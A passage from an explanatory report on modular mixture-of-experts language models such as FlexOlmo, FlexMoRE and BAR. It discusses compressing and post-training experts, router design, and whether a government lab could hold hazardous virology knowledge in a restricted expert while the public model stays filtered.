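The public model's 0.1% probably comes from documents whose openings allow only one plausible continuation. Shi and colleagues think many data owners could tolerate the leakage. For private or sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any single document can affect the weights.

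A small hazardous collection could leak more, because an owner with only a few million tokens of restricted text would be tempted to train on it many times. The mathematics expert made about three passes over its data, while the overfitted model made 100 over its own.

Hazardous knowledge also poses a risk beyond data extraction. Someone who stole the weights of an expert trained on virology could attach them to the public model and ask it questions about the subject, without recovering any of the training documents. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because the expert is supposed to learn the subject. The owner would have to guard the weights as carefully as the documents.

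### Smaller experts and better routers

Each FlexOlmo expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters, or 60% of the public model's size, so seven of them took the model from 7 billion parameters to 37 billion. GRAM's modules added about 6% each. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found in *FlexMoRE* that much of the FlexOlmo experts' size is unnecessary. They took six of the published experts, subtracted the public model's weights from each, and kept a low-rank approximation of the difference, in the same form as a LoRA adapter. With the best rank for each expert, the merged model averaged 47.18 with 10.75 billion parameters, while the full-size version averaged 45.46 with 33.27 billion.

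The compressed experts needed higher ranks for reasoning tests than for knowledge tests. A small virology expert might therefore recall facts well but be worse at working out why an experiment failed. Pirchert and colleagues compressed experts that had already been trained at full size, so their result doesn't show that an adapter could learn as much directly from the documents.

Their work is part of a Danish project to build language models with institutions such as hospitals and public agencies, which often can't share their data. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project aims to let users download only the experts they need and run the combined model on their own hardware.

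Other successors try to improve the router. *DistMoE* (2026) trains experts as FlexOlmo does but reports that scores from different owners' router rows aren't comparable, because the public model's row never trains on public data and so doesn't separate the sources of text well enough. In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) attribute part of the problem to the public documents used to tune the router, which tend to be near-duplicates. They choose more varied documents and train the experts on them as well, and their merged models beat FlexOlmo's method on language and image tests.

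Ai2's *EMO* (2026) drops the predefined subjects and lets experts specialise on their own during pretraining. For a given task, 12.5% of the experts are enough for nearly full performance, which saves memory. But a developer restricting access needs to know which experts contain virology and that the rest of the model contains none.

### Post-training the experts

FlexOlmo covers only pretraining. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended it to post-training and found that keeping the shared layers frozen no longer works. An expert trained to use software tools with those layers frozen scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training. Training the embeddings and output layer as well raised the score to 46.4. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model with the shared layers frozen made no progress. The researchers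 suspect that MLPs alone can absorb new knowledge, but that new behaviour also requires changes in attention.

The BAR method unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage, averages the resulting versions of those layers when it merges the experts, and then trains a new router on 5% of the instruction data. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, the merged model averaged 49.1. Repeating midtraining and post-training on all the data together gave an average of 50.5. Most of the difference was in code, where the retrained model scored 59.6 and the merged model scored 49.9.

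BAR, from Morrison and colleagues, makes it easy to replace one expert. Swapping in a better code expert raised the merged model's code score by 16.5 points and changed its mathematics, tool use and safety scores by at most half a point. Replacing the base model is harder because it requires retraining every expert.

### A government laboratory with its own expert

Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for data that owners can't share for legal or commercial reasons. They didn't test it on hazardous knowledge, but the design suggests that an AI company could train and release an ordinary filtered model, and a government laboratory could train a virology expert for it on the laboratory's own secure computers. Vetted researchers would use the combined model there.

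The laboratory could then use material that no AI company should have, such as unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a dangerous virus. The company would still need to filter its own corpus, but it wouldn't have to store hazardous training data, and anyone who broke into its servers would find only the filtered model.

The public model would be as tamper-resistant as any other filtered model, because creating the expert doesn't change it. The laboratory chooses to freeze the base, but an outsider with the weights could still train all of it.

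If the company kept its weights closed, it would still have to give the laboratory access to them, either by sending a copy or by having the laboratory train inside a secure environment like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. The company also couldn't inspect the restricted documents, so the laboratory would have to do much of the safety testing. Each new public model would need a new expert, which could leave virologists using an older base model, as seems to have happened to OpenAI's biologists with GPT-Rosalind.

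FlexOlmo's router is hard to train because no one is allowed to see all the data. A laboratory with a single restricted expert would largely avoid this problem, because it could train the router on both the restricted documents it already has and general text it can download.

### Whether a late expert can reach parity

Freezing the public expert doesn't guarantee that the specialist keeps its general ability, because the router may send ordinary text to the wrong expert. Before Shi and colleagues tuned their router, the merged model scored 53.2 on five question-answering tests, compared with 58.8 for the public model. Tuning raised the score to 59.8. Post-training did more lasting damage in BAR, where the score for chat and instruction following fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in the merged one. A user who noticed such a problem could switch off the added expert and, if the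 shared layers were still frozen, get exactly the public model.

It is less certain that the specialist would match an unfiltered model on the restricted subject. DatologyAI's models learned a subject less well after pretraining than during it, although Marosi and Antal's filtered model regained most of the Rust ability it lacked. In the closest test of this design, Roland and colleagues trained LoRA branches on a frozen filtered base, and these nearly matched an unfiltered model on the restricted subjects. They also tried small MLPs, which are more like FlexOlmo's experts than LoRA adapters are, and these did about as well.

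Judging by that evidence, which covers only text prediction, an expert attached to a frozen base could probably learn the contents of the virology literature. Learning to plan experiments or diagnose failed ones would probably take reinforcement learning, and Morrison and colleagues had to unfreeze the shared layers for that. A laboratory could unfreeze the shared layers in its own copy without any risk of moving virology into the public model. But the specialist would then be a separate network, so a company hosting both models would have to serve two full sets of weights.
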